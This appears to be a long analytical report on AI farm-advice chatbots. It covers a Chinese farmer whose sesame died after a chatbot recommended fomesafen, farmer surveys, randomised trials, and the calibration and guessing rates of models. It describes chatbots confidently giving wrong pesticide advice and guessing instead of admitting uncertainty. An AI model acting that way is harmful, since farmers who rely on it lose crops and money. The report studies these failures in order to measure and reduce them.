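Fomesafen blocks an enzyme that plants need to make chlorophyll. Chemicals that react with sunlight then build up in the leaf and destroy its cells, often within a day or two. Soybean tolerates fomesafen well, so farmers can spray it over soybean to kill broadleaf weeds. Sesame is also a broadleaf plant, and it lacks this tolerance.

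The timing also points to fomesafen. Haloxyfop kills grasses by stopping them from making fats, which usually takes a week or more, and it does little to broadleaf plants. The other two products are insecticides.

*Evaluation of the efficacy of pre- and post-emergence herbicides in Rabi sesame* (Ramesh, Padmaja and colleagues, 2025) reports a field trial in Hyderabad, India, that provides independent evidence about both herbicides. The researchers sprayed various products over young sesame 18 to 20 days after sowing. The plots in the first three rows of the table had all received another herbicide, pendimethalin, just after sowing. Ranges cover the different doses.

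| Treatment | Visible injury (0–100) | Seed yield (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Pendimethalin only | 0 | 300 |
| Pendimethalin, then haloxyfop | 0 | 300–420 |
| Pendimethalin, then fluazifop and fomesafen | 20 | 150–160 |
| No weed control | Not scored | 210 |
| Kept free of weeds | Not scored | 630 |

The mixture of fomesafen and fluazifop halved the yield compared with pendimethalin alone. Farmers would have done about as well leaving the weeds to grow. The trial didn't test fomesafen by itself, but fomesafen probably caused most of the damage, because fluazifop is a grass killer of the same family as haloxyfop, which caused no visible injury. The half of the chatbot's weedkiller advice that recommended haloxyfop therefore suited the crop.

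The injured sesame in the Hyderabad trial recovered, but Wu's died. The reason for the difference is uncertain because the reports from 新快报 (New Express) and IT之家 (ITHome) do not give the dose. Wu may have used more fomesafen. Drones also spray much less water per hectare than the 500 litres used in the trial, which makes each droplet more concentrated, and the other products in the tank may have helped the herbicide enter the leaves.

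The chatbot's plan would have made more sense for soybean, where farmers combine a grass herbicide with fomesafen to control both kinds of weed. The chatbot may have taken soybean advice from the internet and changed the name of the crop, although nobody has traced the source. If so, it made the same kind of mistake as ChatGPT did in its insecticide advice for Californian rice.

A good answer for sesame was also hard to find. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Status and suggestions for weed control in sesame fields in China*, found 86 weed species in the country's sesame fields and only 15 herbicides in use. Broadleaf weeds were difficult to control almost everywhere, partly because few suitable products exist. An honest plan might have recommended haloxyfop for the grasses and hoeing for the other weeds. Hoeing 10 hectares is a lot of work, and that answer would have disappointed a farmer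 who had asked for a drone plan.

### How reliable the account is

The reporter saw the chat record, which is much stronger evidence than a farmer's recollection. Pesticide dealers near Wu's farm confirmed that fomesafen is a soybean herbicide, and agricultural technicians said that spraying it over a whole field of another crop would certainly kill the plants. The Hyderabad result suggests that "certainly" is too strong but supports the view that fomesafen harms sesame.

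The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer's entire sesame crop* (2026) reports that technicians inspected the field afterwards, but 新快报 (New Express) quotes technicians without mentioning an inspection. Neither New Express nor ITHome reports a laboratory test of the dead plants, which could have ruled out a mislabelled product or residue from an earlier job in the drone's tank. They also don't say where Wu bought the fomesafen or whether the seller asked which crop it was for.

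The story spread widely, but the coverage adds little to the evidence because many outlets repeated the same interview. The state broadcaster CCTV News carried the story, as 潇湘晨报's *大爷听AI洒农药150亩苗一夜枯萎* (2026) shows. Repetition also introduced errors. The incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the case as *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026). The title gives the area in acres instead of mu, which makes the field six times too large. The monitor's summary of the case is AI-generated.

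Wu was unlike most farmers who use the advisory services in Africa and India. His field was five times the usual two-hectare limit for a smallholding, and he had a drone. He could also have asked a person for advice, which a farmer in Malawi may not be able to do. 百姓关注 (the Guizhou channel) reports that Anhui runs a farm hotline, 12316, where trained staff answer questions about pesticides, and that township technicians can visit fields.

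However, the danger of one bad recipe does not depend on farm size. At Wu's estimated loss of 15,000 yuan per hectare, a farmer with half a hectare would lose about $1,000, more than Alex Maere earned from the potatoes that paid his children's school fees. A large farm even has one advantage if it is sprayed by hand. A smallholder can spray everything in one morning, but treating 10 hectares with a knapsack sprayer would take a week or more, so the first dying plants would appear while most of the field was still untouched.

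### What the operators' records show

Operators hold the best evidence on wrong advice because they can store every question and reply, but they mostly publish data on use. By late 2024, FarmerChat's logs held 300,000 questions from 15,000 farmers, an average of 20 each. Farmers came back, which they would be unlikely to do if the answers were useless. But repeat use does not rule out wrong advice, since Wu also kept going back to his chatbot until July.

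Digital Green also tracks questions that FarmerChat can't answer, which helps staff find gaps in the library. If many farmers in one district ask about sesame and get no answer, staff know to add material on it. This tracking doesn't help staff find wrong answers, because the software counts those questions as answered. Wu's plan was complete and on the right topic, and he acted on it, so most measures of use would have counted it as a success.

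Digital Green's staff check a share of conversations by hand. How many wrong answers they find depends on the size of that share and on what they compare the answers with. If one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, the 300,000 questions would have produced about 300 dangerous answers, and a team that read 1% of the conversations would see about three. A reviewer without the product label might approve all three, since "fomesafen for broadleaf weeds" is correct advice for some crops.

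Digital Green has been more open about failures than most operators. It published the figures on farmers' rejected photographs and the list of Hindi words that its speech recognition gets wrong. These records show where the software failed, but they don't cover what farmers did afterward, so they cannot show whether anyone bought the wrong product as a result.

Opportunity International's 2024 trial of Ulangizi in Malawi had 150 users, too few to detect rare but serious losses. If the advice caused a serious loss for one user in 100, there would be a 22% chance that a group of 150 had none (0.99¹⁵⁰). Even a trial that followed all 150 to harvest and found no losses could only rule out rates above about 2%. At that rate, a service with 100,000 farmers would harm about 2,000 of them. A small pilot can show whether people can use a chatbot, and it may uncover common mistakes, but it cannot establish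 that the advice is safe at national scale.

Kisan e-Mitra's 9.5 million queries provide little evidence about crop losses because they concern a payment scheme. If the chatbot wrongly told a farmer that she didn't qualify, she could miss 6,000 rupees a year, and the usage totals would include her call without marking the error. Bharat-VISTAAR does give crop advice, but it has been open only since February 2026, and its published totals of farmers and queries don't include the number of wrong answers.

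### Why few losses become public

Losses from bad advice are hard to recognise because a poor harvest can have several causes at once. In the Hyderabad trial, sesame sprayed with fomesafen visibly recovered but then produced half as much seed. Ramesh and colleagues could measure the loss because they had untreated plots beside the treated ones. A farmer with a single field would see plants that looked healthy again and might blame the rain for the poor harvest.

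Wu's loss was unusually easy to identify because the whole field died overnight, a single spraying caused it, and he had a written record of the advice. A farmer who rings a telephone service usually has no transcript. She may remember being told to spray but not the product or the dose, and the only recording is on the operator's servers. The Anhui journalists who called the 12316 hotline advised farmers to keep their AI conversations and pesticide lists as evidence. This is sensible for app users, but a farmer with a basic phone has no written advice to keep unless the operator texts it to her.

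Other mistakes by Doubao have become public partly because they were easy to check. 财通社 (a financial news outlet) describes a user who asked about an airline refund and was told the fee would be 5%. The actual fee was 40%, which cost him 600 yuan, and he sued. He could spot the error within minutes by comparing the two numbers, but farmers have no record of what their harvest would have been with better advice.

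A farmer who links a crop loss to AI advice may still not report it. She may not know whom to complain to, or may feel foolish for having trusted a machine. In services that work through support agents, she would have to complain to a neighbour who recommended the chatbot. Operators that depend on grants or government contracts have little reason to publicise her complaint, and no known rule in Kenya, Malawi or India requires them to report crop losses linked to AI advice. The OECD's monitor draws on news coverage, so it omits cases that journalists don't cover.

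The absence of news stories about harmed farmers is weak evidence that few were harmed. The expected number of stories equals the number of questions, times the share of answers that cause harm, times the chance that a harmed farmer's story gets into the news. The chance of finding no stories falls below 5% only if the expected number is above about three. Assuming a one-in-1,000 chance of coverage, the expected number for FarmerChat's first 300,000 questions reaches three only if 1% of answers cause harm. Under that assumption, finding no stories is compatible with anything from no harmed farmers to nearly 3,000.

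The true figure may be close to the bottom of that range. Many questions concern planting dates or prices, where a mistake does little harm, and farmers often ignore advice or ask a neighbour as well. The one-in-1,000 chance is also an assumption, and journalists have shown keen interest in AI failures since Wu's case. But none of this can replace a count of wrong answers from the operators.

### Whether specialised services are safer

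Wu's case may be weak evidence about the farm advisory services, because Doubao has no knowledge base of its own, whereas FarmerChat has a chosen library and Ulangizi follows ministry guidance. The lack of known disasters may therefore reflect better design as well as poor reporting.

Earlier tests give this argument some support. All five existing models in the Bengali benchmark were more accurate when given official source text, and ExtensionBot beat the general chatbots on herbicide labels. Good sources seem to help with the kind of question involved in Wu's crop loss, although the chatbots still failed many questions with such sources.

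Whether such a service would have saved the sesame depends on what its library contained. A list of banned products, like the one in FarmerChat's Kenyan dairy library, would not have excluded fomesafen, which is legal on soybean. The service would have needed a list of products approved for each crop and software that removed any product not on it. If the library had nothing on sesame, the result would depend on whether the model gave no answer or answered from its general training.

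Wu also had advantages that many users of the specialised services lack. He used Chinese, which has an enormous amount of digital text, and had the full plan in writing. A Chichewa speaker who gets her answer through a support agent, or a caller in Bihar who hears it once over a bad line, also faces the risk of errors in speech recognition and translation. A specialised service may therefore have better sources than Doubao and still give some farmers worse answers.

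Even if the specialised services are much safer, farmers will also use general chatbots, which are free, already on many phones and answer almost any question. If an operator makes its service more cautious, some of the farmers it turns away may put the same question to a general chatbot, as Wu did.

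## Farmer surveys and field trials

Two surveys from 2025 found that most farmers who use AI advice services like them and say they act on the advice. Neither survey checked whether the advice was correct. Randomised trials, in which chance decides which farmers are offered a service, can show whether it raises harvests or incomes. At least four such trials of farm chatbots are under way in Africa, but none has reported results. Earlier trials of advice by telephone and text message found small average benefits, but people rather than AI wrote the advice.

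### FarmerChat users in Kenya

The most detailed survey is 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025). 60 Decibels, a research company that interviews customers by phone, spoke to 450 FarmerChat users in July and August 2025. Digital Green supplied contact details for 7,131 Kenyans who had used the service at least once since January, and the interviewers called a random selection, of whom only 19% responded.

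Those who did respond were very satisfied. When asked how likely they were to recommend FarmerChat, two thirds gave it 9 or 10 out of 10, and only 4% gave it 6 or less. The difference between those shares, a common measure of satisfaction called the net promoter score, was 63, compared with 35 for a group of 48 advisory services in East Africa. Of the respondents, 70% said they had applied the app's advice in the past 30 days, and 79% said they had passed it on in that time.

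Because the response rate was low, the figures for all users could be quite different. If none of the people who didn't respond had applied any advice, the true share would be 13% instead of 70%, and if all of them had, it would be 94%, though neither extreme is likely. In Digital Green's in-app survey, 60% of active users in Kenya said they applied its advice, which suggests that 70% is a little high. But people who have given up on the app are unlikely to answer either survey.

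The respondents also had far more schooling than most smallholders. About half (51%) had been to a university or polytechnic, while 12% had only primary education and 1% had none. The last two groups total about 59 people, too few to estimate any percentage to within 10 points. Typed search was among the most useful features for 80% of respondents, and voice search for 19%. The survey therefore contains almost no evidence about farmers who can't read, or about the speech recognition errors that affect them most. It does represent small farms, since the median respondent had one acre (0.4 hectares).

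When users share advice, bad advice can also reach more people. Respondents who passed advice on had typically told five men and four women. One user asked what would kill the weeds in Napier grass, a fodder crop, without harming the grass. FarmerChat suggested 2,4-D, a herbicide that kills broadleaf plants, and said to follow the manufacturer's dosage instructions. The user later told the interviewer that the question had been for someone else, who bought the product and sprayed it successfully. The user could not remember the product's name. The published reply does not mention protective clothing or how long to wait before feeding the grass to animals. Even if it had, the other farmer would have depended on the user to pass those details on.

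### What farmers did and what the app had said

Most surveys have to rely on farmers' own reports that they followed the advice. 60 Decibels tried to check these reports against Digital Green's records of each user's last three questions and the replies. The interviewer named the topic of a question, asked whether the farmer remembered asking it, and then asked what they had done as a result. Interviewers could see the questions but not the replies, so they could not hint at the expected action. Analysts then compared the farmer's account with the reply.

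| Result | Farmers | Share of all 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered at least one question | 432 | 96% |
| Described an action that analysts could compare with the reply | 282 | 63% |
| Action matched the reply fully or partly | About 220 | 49% |
| Action matched the reply fully | About 110 | 24% |

The 49% is a share of all respondents, including those who did nothing, although the survey's summary presents it as a share of farmers' actions. Among the 282 farmers who described an action, 39% had followed the app's reply fully, 41% had followed it partly, and 20% had done something else. One farmer in the last group bought pesticides after FarmerChat recommended a unit for rearing black soldier flies.

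A partial match can be quite loose, and even satisfied farmers sometimes did things that were not in the reply. One asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs, and FarmerChat recommended two or three balanced meals. The farmer raised the daily ration from 50 to 70 kilograms, added young maize plants, and reported that milk production rose from 18 to 22 litres. The larger ration may have been good for the cow, but the published reply does not recommend it. If farmers treat pesticide advice as loosely, some will ignore a dangerous dose and others will change a safe dose to a dangerous one, and grading the app's replies would not reveal either.

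A match does not prove the advice was right or that the app caused the action. The sesame grower in Chuzhou who lost his crop would have counted as a complete match, and a farmer who asks about drying grain was probably going to dry it anyway. The 96% recall rate is also inflated because interviewers had just reminded the farmers what they had asked.

### Trust, understanding and money

In the Kenyan survey, 82% of respondents called FarmerChat's recommendations "very trustworthy", but only 64% found all of the information easy to understand. Among the rest, the most common complaint was difficult language, followed by poorly explained terms. Some asked for simpler English.

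Women trusted FarmerChat more than men did (90% of women and 79% of men called it "very trustworthy"), although fewer women found everything easy to understand (58%, against 66% of men). Women were also much more likely to have first heard of the app at a training session, so some of their trust may come from the trainers, who cannot check the app's future replies.

About 71% of farmers who said they understood all or most of the information had applied some of it, compared with 51% of those who understood less. The survey's text describes these as the shares who did not apply advice, but that is impossible if 70% of all farmers did. All these figures rely on farmers' own judgement of how well they understood. Nobody asked them to repeat a dose or say how many days to wait before harvest, so a farmer who had misunderstood without realising it would count as having understood.

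60 Decibels had also surveyed more than 800 users of the AIEP pilots in Kenya and Bihar, in early 2025 according to BMZ Digital.Global's *From waiting weeks to instant answers*. The table compares the two surveys, using Collis and colleagues' summary of the earlier one.

| | FarmerChat, Kenya | AIEP pilots, Kenya and Bihar |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 28% | 38% |
| University, polytechnic or similar education | 51% | 30% |
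| Net promoter score | 63 | 60 |
| Did not find the information easy to understand | 36% (not all of it easy) | 33% |
| Did not act because of money or unavailable inputs | 19% money, 7% availability | 50% for the two together |

The last row covers only farmers who had not applied the advice. In the FarmerChat survey, 71% of them said they planned to apply it later, though they may have said so out of politeness. Among the AIEP respondents, half of them blamed a lack of money or inputs. The AIEP respondents had less formal education than the FarmerChat respondents and may also have had less money, which would help explain that answer.

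Farmers with less education were more likely to have difficulty understanding the AIEP services. This is a serious problem for pilots that, according to *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, targeted "low-literate and low-digital-skill populations". Since 30% of the respondents had some higher education, the share of intended users who have difficulty understanding the services is probably above 33%.

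A correct recommendation can still be useless to a farmer who can't pay for it. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan maize grower who learns from an app that she has fall armyworm, then finds that the recommended spray costs too much. A farmer in her position might buy a cheaper product or half the recommended amount, and either choice can make the treatment fail. Neither survey reports how often farmers do this.

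### What satisfaction cannot show

Farmers can tell whether a reply was quick, clear and friendly, and they may see within days whether the pests died, but they can't see pesticide residue on their beans or a safety instruction the app left out. In the Kenyan survey, 94% of respondents said FarmerChat had answered their questions completely. In Digital Green's own Bihar benchmark, however, the fine-tuned model with the best recall covered only about half of the facts experts wanted included. The Kenyan service used different documents and may have been more complete, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many farmers did not notice what was missing.

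Only 8 of the 450 farmers complained of inaccurate information. Most errors probably went unnoticed, because the number of farmers who received a wrong answer would be close to 8 only if FarmerChat were far more accurate than the models in the Bihar and Bengali benchmarks.

60 Decibels combines three of its survey questions into an index of "meaningful use", which it describes as a predictor of impact. Meaningful users are very likely to recommend the service, say it met most or all of their needs, and credit it with a "much better" season. FarmerChat scored 61%, against a Kenyan benchmark of 27%. All three answers are opinions, and a farmer who had good rain could easily credit the app with the harvest. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) nevertheless presents 60 Decibels' 2025 research as an impact study and cites the 70% who applied advice as a sign that the approach is working.

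Smaller surveys have the same weakness. Li and colleagues surveyed 36 Ghanaian users of Pezego, an AI system in which extension officers check the answers. Most estimated that it had saved more than half of their crop, which the researchers interpret as a direct positive effect on livelihoods. But the survey had no comparison group, and farmers could not know what would have happened to their fields without the advice.

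IFPRI and Digital Green have started more useful work, observing users in India and Kenya and reviewing the agronomy of the replies those users receive. Full results are still to come. Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* reports an early observation that farmers trust advice more when it agrees with their own experience and with what other advisers say. This would help them reject absurd recommendations, but it could also make them reject correct advice that contradicts a bad habit, such as spraying too often.

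### Earlier trials of advice by phone

The trial with the strongest evidence on crop losses tested a service without a chatbot. Ama Krushi, in the Indian state of Odisha, sends farmers weekly voice messages and lets them record questions for agronomists, who reply within a few days. For *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (2025), Cole, Goldberg and colleagues recruited 13,675 rice farmers in 2021 and 2022 and invited a random half to register. They surveyed the 5,204 farmers recruited in 2021 about both seasons.

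Farmers offered the service had rice yields 1.74% higher on average, or about 40 kilograms per hectare at the state's average yield. Their total harvests were 4.12% larger. In the second season they were also less likely to lose more than half of their rice. Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, an opinion piece based on the study, puts that reduction at 10% overall and 26% for severe losses from pests and diseases. The service made almost no difference where rivers flooded suddenly early in the season.

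The crop-loss result relies on farmers' own reports. Satellite estimates of yields on their main plots showed a gain in the first season but none in the second, which is the season the crop-loss figures cover. Cole and colleagues attribute the difference to changes in the area farmers planted, which the original plot measurements did not capture. Two of the researchers worked for Precision Development, the non-profit that developed Ama Krushi, and a third sat on its board. Even so, random assignment makes the trial much better evidence than a satisfaction survey.

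Evidence from Ama Krushi, which gave farmers recorded advice by phone, is less informative about AI advice. An agronomist could check one Ama Krushi message before thousands of farmers heard it, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time. A chatbot also replies in seconds, which could save a crop that would be lost while a farmer waited for Ama Krushi's recorded answer.

Text-message experiments generally found small effects. Collis and colleagues describe the benefits as modest and the cost as low. In six East African studies, the messages mainly encouraged farmers to apply lime and fertiliser, a much simpler task than diagnosing a disease. Cole and colleagues also cite a 2012 study in which sending price information and weather forecasts to Indian farmers' phones had no effect on their methods, losses or sales. Across seven digital programmes in Asia and Africa, the average gain in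 yield was 4%.

These results make some claims about AI services look implausibly large. The World Bank article on AI advice credits Virtual Agronomist with yield increases of 1.6 times and profit gains of "up to 4.7 times", which is a maximum rather than an average. A farmer who starts using fertiliser can see a big increase, but part of it is due to the fertiliser itself, which someone had to pay for.

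An IFPRI trial casts some doubt on how much farmers benefit from tailored advice, which should be a chatbot's main advantage over a text message. *Impacts of Personalized Picture-based Crop Advisories* (Ceballos, Chugh and Kramer, 2024) describes the trial, which covered 257 villages in Kenya and the Indian state of Haryana over three seasons. It included about 3,250 farmers, who grew wheat, rice and tomatoes in India and maize, sorghum and legumes in Kenya. In half of the villages, agronomists looked at phone pictures of each farmer's crop and sent advice, usually within 48 hours. Farmers in the other half received general advice.

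Compared with general advice, personal advice did not significantly raise yields, profits or incomes, or reduce crop damage, but it slightly reduced fertiliser and pesticide use. The farmers who received it did not find it more personal, so the result may reflect how the agronomists wrote their messages more than the value of tailoring. Farmers who read more messages did better in both groups, but they may have been keener farmers to begin with. Both groups received advice, so the comparison doesn't show that advice is useless. A farmer who asks a chatbot about a pest she has just found may benefit more than one who receives routine comments on a photograph.

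### The chatbot trials under way

The largest of the new trials is testing FarmerChat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya, with about 3,000 farmers. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes the plan, which was registered before the main work began. A computer assigned 150 villages to each of four groups. One group gets help installing FarmerChat, one sees a video of a local farmer meant to raise aspirations, one gets both, and one gets neither. Researchers can compare 300 villages that have the app with 300 that don't, and see whether the video makes farmers more willing to use it.

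The main outcomes are use of extension services, knowledge, adoption of good practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions. Production, income, consumption and food security are secondary. In April 2026, the researchers updated their plan in the AEA RCT Registry, splitting the 300 FarmerChat villages into three groups of 100. In one group, Digital Green will sign up more farmers. In another, the researchers will organise sessions where users share their experiences and give Digital Green feedback. The third group will receive nothing further. The study ends in March 2027. Because FarmerChat is free, farmers in the comparison villages can also install it. If they do, the study would underestimate its effect.

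IFPRI and several universities are testing FarmerChat in 317 villages in Oromia, Ethiopia. AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026) describes three groups. In the first, extension agents learn to use the app. In the second, they also encourage farmers to install it. In the third, they receive no training. The trial may show whether the app works better when agents use it or when farmers use it themselves, but it runs until January 2028.

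J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, is running a smaller pilot in Kenya from February 2026 to January 2027. According to J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders*, farmers get a WhatsApp chatbot that advises on crops and notifies local "agripreneurs", who sell inputs and give advice. The pilot compares this package with the usual service, so it cannot separate the effect of the advice from that of better contact with a supplier. The planned full trial will therefore add a group that receives only the advice.

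*AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* (Chamberlin, Gebrekidan and Oyinbo, 2026) describes a planned trial in northern Nigeria that could show whether farmers invest more wisely when a chatbot explains that returns are uncertain. All 1,680 maize-growing households in the study will get a chatbot. In a quarter of the 240 villages, it will recommend a fertiliser package and give single figures for the likely returns. In the rest, it will also explain how weather and prices could change those returns, and some farmers will also see a video or play an investment game. Because every household will get a chatbot, the trial can't show whether AI advice is better than none.

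The closest completed test of a chatbot adviser involved small businesses. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen Kenyan entrepreneurs a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp and found no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. This may mean that the advice did nothing, or that it helped some businesses and hurt others.

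### Whether the trials would detect harm

None of the public plans for the four farm chatbot trials lists crop loss, pesticide poisoning or money wasted on the wrong product as an outcome. The closest outcome is "technology-related anxiety", which the Ethiopian team will measure. Yields and incomes reflect failed crops, but only as part of an average.

That average can hide rare disasters. The Ethiopian trial can reliably detect a change in farm revenue of about 21% or more. If bad advice wiped out the entire revenue of one farmer in 50, the average would fall by only 2%, which is too little for the trial to detect. The Nakuru trial has about 1,500 farmers in villages with the app. If one user in 1,000 lost a crop to bad advice each season, the researchers would expect only one or two such losses a season and would have nothing to distinguish them from losses to drought or disease.

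Ama Krushi's evaluators measured severe crop loss, which is a clear improvement, but this measure shows only the net effect. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 farmers would lose most of their rice without a service, and 90 would with it. The service may have prevented ten losses and caused none, or prevented fifteen and caused five. To find out which happened, researchers would have to examine the failed fields and compare the advice each farmer received with what she did. FarmerChat's chat records make this possible, as the Kenyan recall test showed.

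Slow results are another limitation. The operator of the Ethiopian trial may have replaced the language model several times by the time the trial ends in 2028. A good result would still be useful evidence that farmers can benefit from this kind of service, but a change of model can introduce new errors without noticeably changing the average outcome.

### What AI advice replaces

Whether an imperfect chatbot makes farmers safer depends on where they would otherwise get advice. Most smallholders would not have asked an extension officer. In the Odisha study, only 25% of farmers had sought information from government agents, and most named other farmers and input dealers as their main source. The Kenyan FarmerChat users most often trusted friends and family (45%) and social media (43%), followed by extension workers (33%) and dealers (25%).

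Dealers have a conflict of interest because, as Pethe points out, their income depends on what they recommend. A dealer earns nothing by telling a farmer that her yellow leaves need no pesticide, and he may suggest whatever he has in stock. A charity that runs a chatbot has no such incentive. That advantage may shrink when the chatbot also connects farmers with sellers of fertiliser and seed, as it does in the J-PAL pilot.

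Neighbours have no sales target, but they may diagnose poorly, as untrained farmers' low scores in the Tanzanian cassava test suggest. A neighbour standing in the field would probably do better than someone looking at a single picture, and would know what worked nearby last year. But for a disease that is new to the area, an app that is right most of the time is probably a better guide than a neighbour who has never seen it.

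The case for an imperfect tool is therefore fairly strong for diagnosis but much weaker for pesticide doses, because none of these surveys and trials measured how often dealers or neighbours get doses wrong. Dealers' incentives are a reason to suspect bad advice but do not show how common it is. Dealers also have the container in front of them and know the local products. In the Chuzhou case, nearby dealers confirmed that fomesafen was a soybean herbicide.

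Whether a chatbot reduces harm depends on what its users would have done without it. Suppose that dealers give dangerous pesticide advice to 15% of customers and a chatbot gives it to 5% of users. If 1,000 farmers switch from dealers to the chatbot, the number who receive dangerous advice falls from 150 to 50. But if the chatbot also persuades 1,000 farmers to spray who would not otherwise have done so, another 50 receive dangerous advice. The total is still lower than it would have been without the chatbot, unless the chatbot adds more than two new sprayers for every farmer who leaves a dealer. Different error rates could easily reverse this result.

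Many farmers will use both a chatbot and an agrovet, a shop that sells farm and veterinary supplies. One of the Kenyan respondents said he confirms FarmerChat's recommendations with the agrovet before applying them. This gives him two chances to catch a mistake, provided the shopkeeper reads the label and doesn't simply sell him what he asks for. A farmer who arrives with the name of a product may also be harder to talk into buying one he doesn't need.

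A chatbot's errors can also spread further than a dealer's. A careless dealer endangers the customers of one shop, and the next village may have a better dealer. A chatbot that misreads a fertiliser table or confuses two crops can repeat the mistake to everyone who asks the same question, and FarmerChat now has over a million users, according to Rural 21. But if someone finds the mistake, Digital Green can correct it for all of them at once, whereas retraining every dealer in Kenya would take much longer.

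## Overconfidence, refusal and clarifying questions

An advice service can harm fewer farmers, without any added knowledge of farming, by declining questions it would answer incorrectly. To do this, it needs a usable measure of how uncertain its answers are. The leading models differ greatly in how often they guess when they lack a fact, and their confidence tends to be less reliable in African and Asian languages than in English.

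### Measuring calibration

*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) sorts the ways of estimating a model's confidence into four groups. Software can read the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree, have the model judge its own answer, or have the model state how sure it is. Repeating the question is slow, which matters on a phone call.

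To check calibration, researchers group answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that were correct. The table shows this comparison for 1,000 pesticide answers from an imaginary chatbot.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 350 | 70% | 20 points |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |
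| All answers | 1,000 | 630 | 63% | 13 points (weighted average) |

The weighted average in the last row is the expected calibration error. Each gap counts in proportion to the number of answers in its group, so the error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 13 points, which researchers write as 13% or 0.13. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero. The measure uses the size of each gap but not its direction, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can get the same score.

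If the chatbot had given 63% confidence for every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could tell which answers to doubt. Researchers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 50% when confidence separates them no better than chance and 100% when the separation is perfect.

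An operator can correct poor calibration if separation is good. Once experts have checked enough answers to show that those scored 90% are correct only 70% of the time, the software can relabel that score as 70%. If separation is close to 50%, relabelling does not help.

### When answering beats referring

How confident a service should be before it answers depends on what a right answer, a wrong answer and a referral are each worth to the farmer. Suppose right advice gains her $60, wrong advice loses her $200, and referral to an expert gains her $20, because the expert's answer is better but arrives late. These amounts are invented, but the method works with any others.

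If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth 60*p* − 200(1 − *p*) on average. The service should answer when that exceeds $20:

60*p* − 200(1 − *p*) > 20, so 260*p* > 220, so *p* > 0.846.

Answering is therefore better than referring the question only when confidence is above about 85%. In general, the threshold is (*L* + *R*) ÷ (*L* + *G*), where *G* is the gain from a correct answer, *L* is the loss from a wrong one, and *R* is the value of a referral. The threshold varies widely with the kind of question.

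| Situation | Right advice | Wrong advice | Referral | Answer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | +$60 | −$200 | +$20 | 85% |
| Mistakes are cheap, as with some planting dates | +$60 | −$20 | +$20 | 50% |
| Mistakes are very costly, as with a highly toxic insecticide | +$60 | −$2,000 | +$20 | 98% |
| No expert is available | +$60 | −$200 | $0 | 77% |

A single confidence cut-off for a whole service will therefore be too strict for some questions and too lax for others.

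The rule fails when the model is overconfident. A model that is 90% confident clears the 85% threshold, and if it were right 90% of the time, each answer would be worth $34 on average. If it is right only 70% of the time, each answer is worth 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 200 = −$18, so the farmer would be $18 better off with no answer and $38 better off with a referral.

The imaginary chatbot in the first table would answer the 500 questions it was most confident about and refer the other 500. The answers would lose $9,000 and the referrals would gain $10,000, so the service would be worth $1,000. Referring all 1,000 questions would be worth $20,000. If the chatbot's confidence in the top group were accurate, the same rule would produce $27,000.

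### How often current models guess

The latest figures on guessing come from Artificial Analysis, an independent company that tests AI models. Its AA-Omniscience test asks for facts that only a specialist is likely to know. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not answer fully correctly, which also include partial answers and admissions of not knowing.

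Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59% of those questions and GPT-6.2 Sol on 55%, both at the highest effort setting. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had reported wrong-guess rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

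These rates do not always fall as models improve. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra cut OpenAI's rate from 92% to 51% on an earlier version of the test. On the current version, GPT-6 Astra was at 50%, and its successor is at 59%. The effort setting also affects the rate. Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, compared with the 11% it scored on high. An operator that changes the model or the setting may therefore change how often its service guesses, even if the answers read much the same.

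A rate of 59% also does not mean that 59% of answers are wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score (percentage correct minus percentage wrong) of 67, so it must be wrong on about 12% of all questions, or 57% of those it does not get right. Its guessing rate is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's, but it has fewer occasions to guess than a model that answers fewer questions correctly.

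The test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) covers business, law, health, software, science and engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, but not agriculture. Each question has one short, exact answer and includes all the context a model needs, which removes the vagueness of a real farmer's question. The models have no documents or web search, so the results are of little use for judging a service that retrieves passages from a good library. They are also told to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A farm service that doesn't give that instruction may get more guesses.

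### Confidence outside English

Calibration in English is a poor guide to calibration in a farmer's own language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight families of fairly small open models on human-translated multiple-choice exam questions. The table shows two of them. LLaMA3's developers focused on English when they refined its behaviour, while Aya's prioritised covering many languages.

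| Language | LLaMA3 accuracy | LLaMA3 calibration error | LLaMA3 separation | Aya accuracy | Aya calibration error | Aya separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
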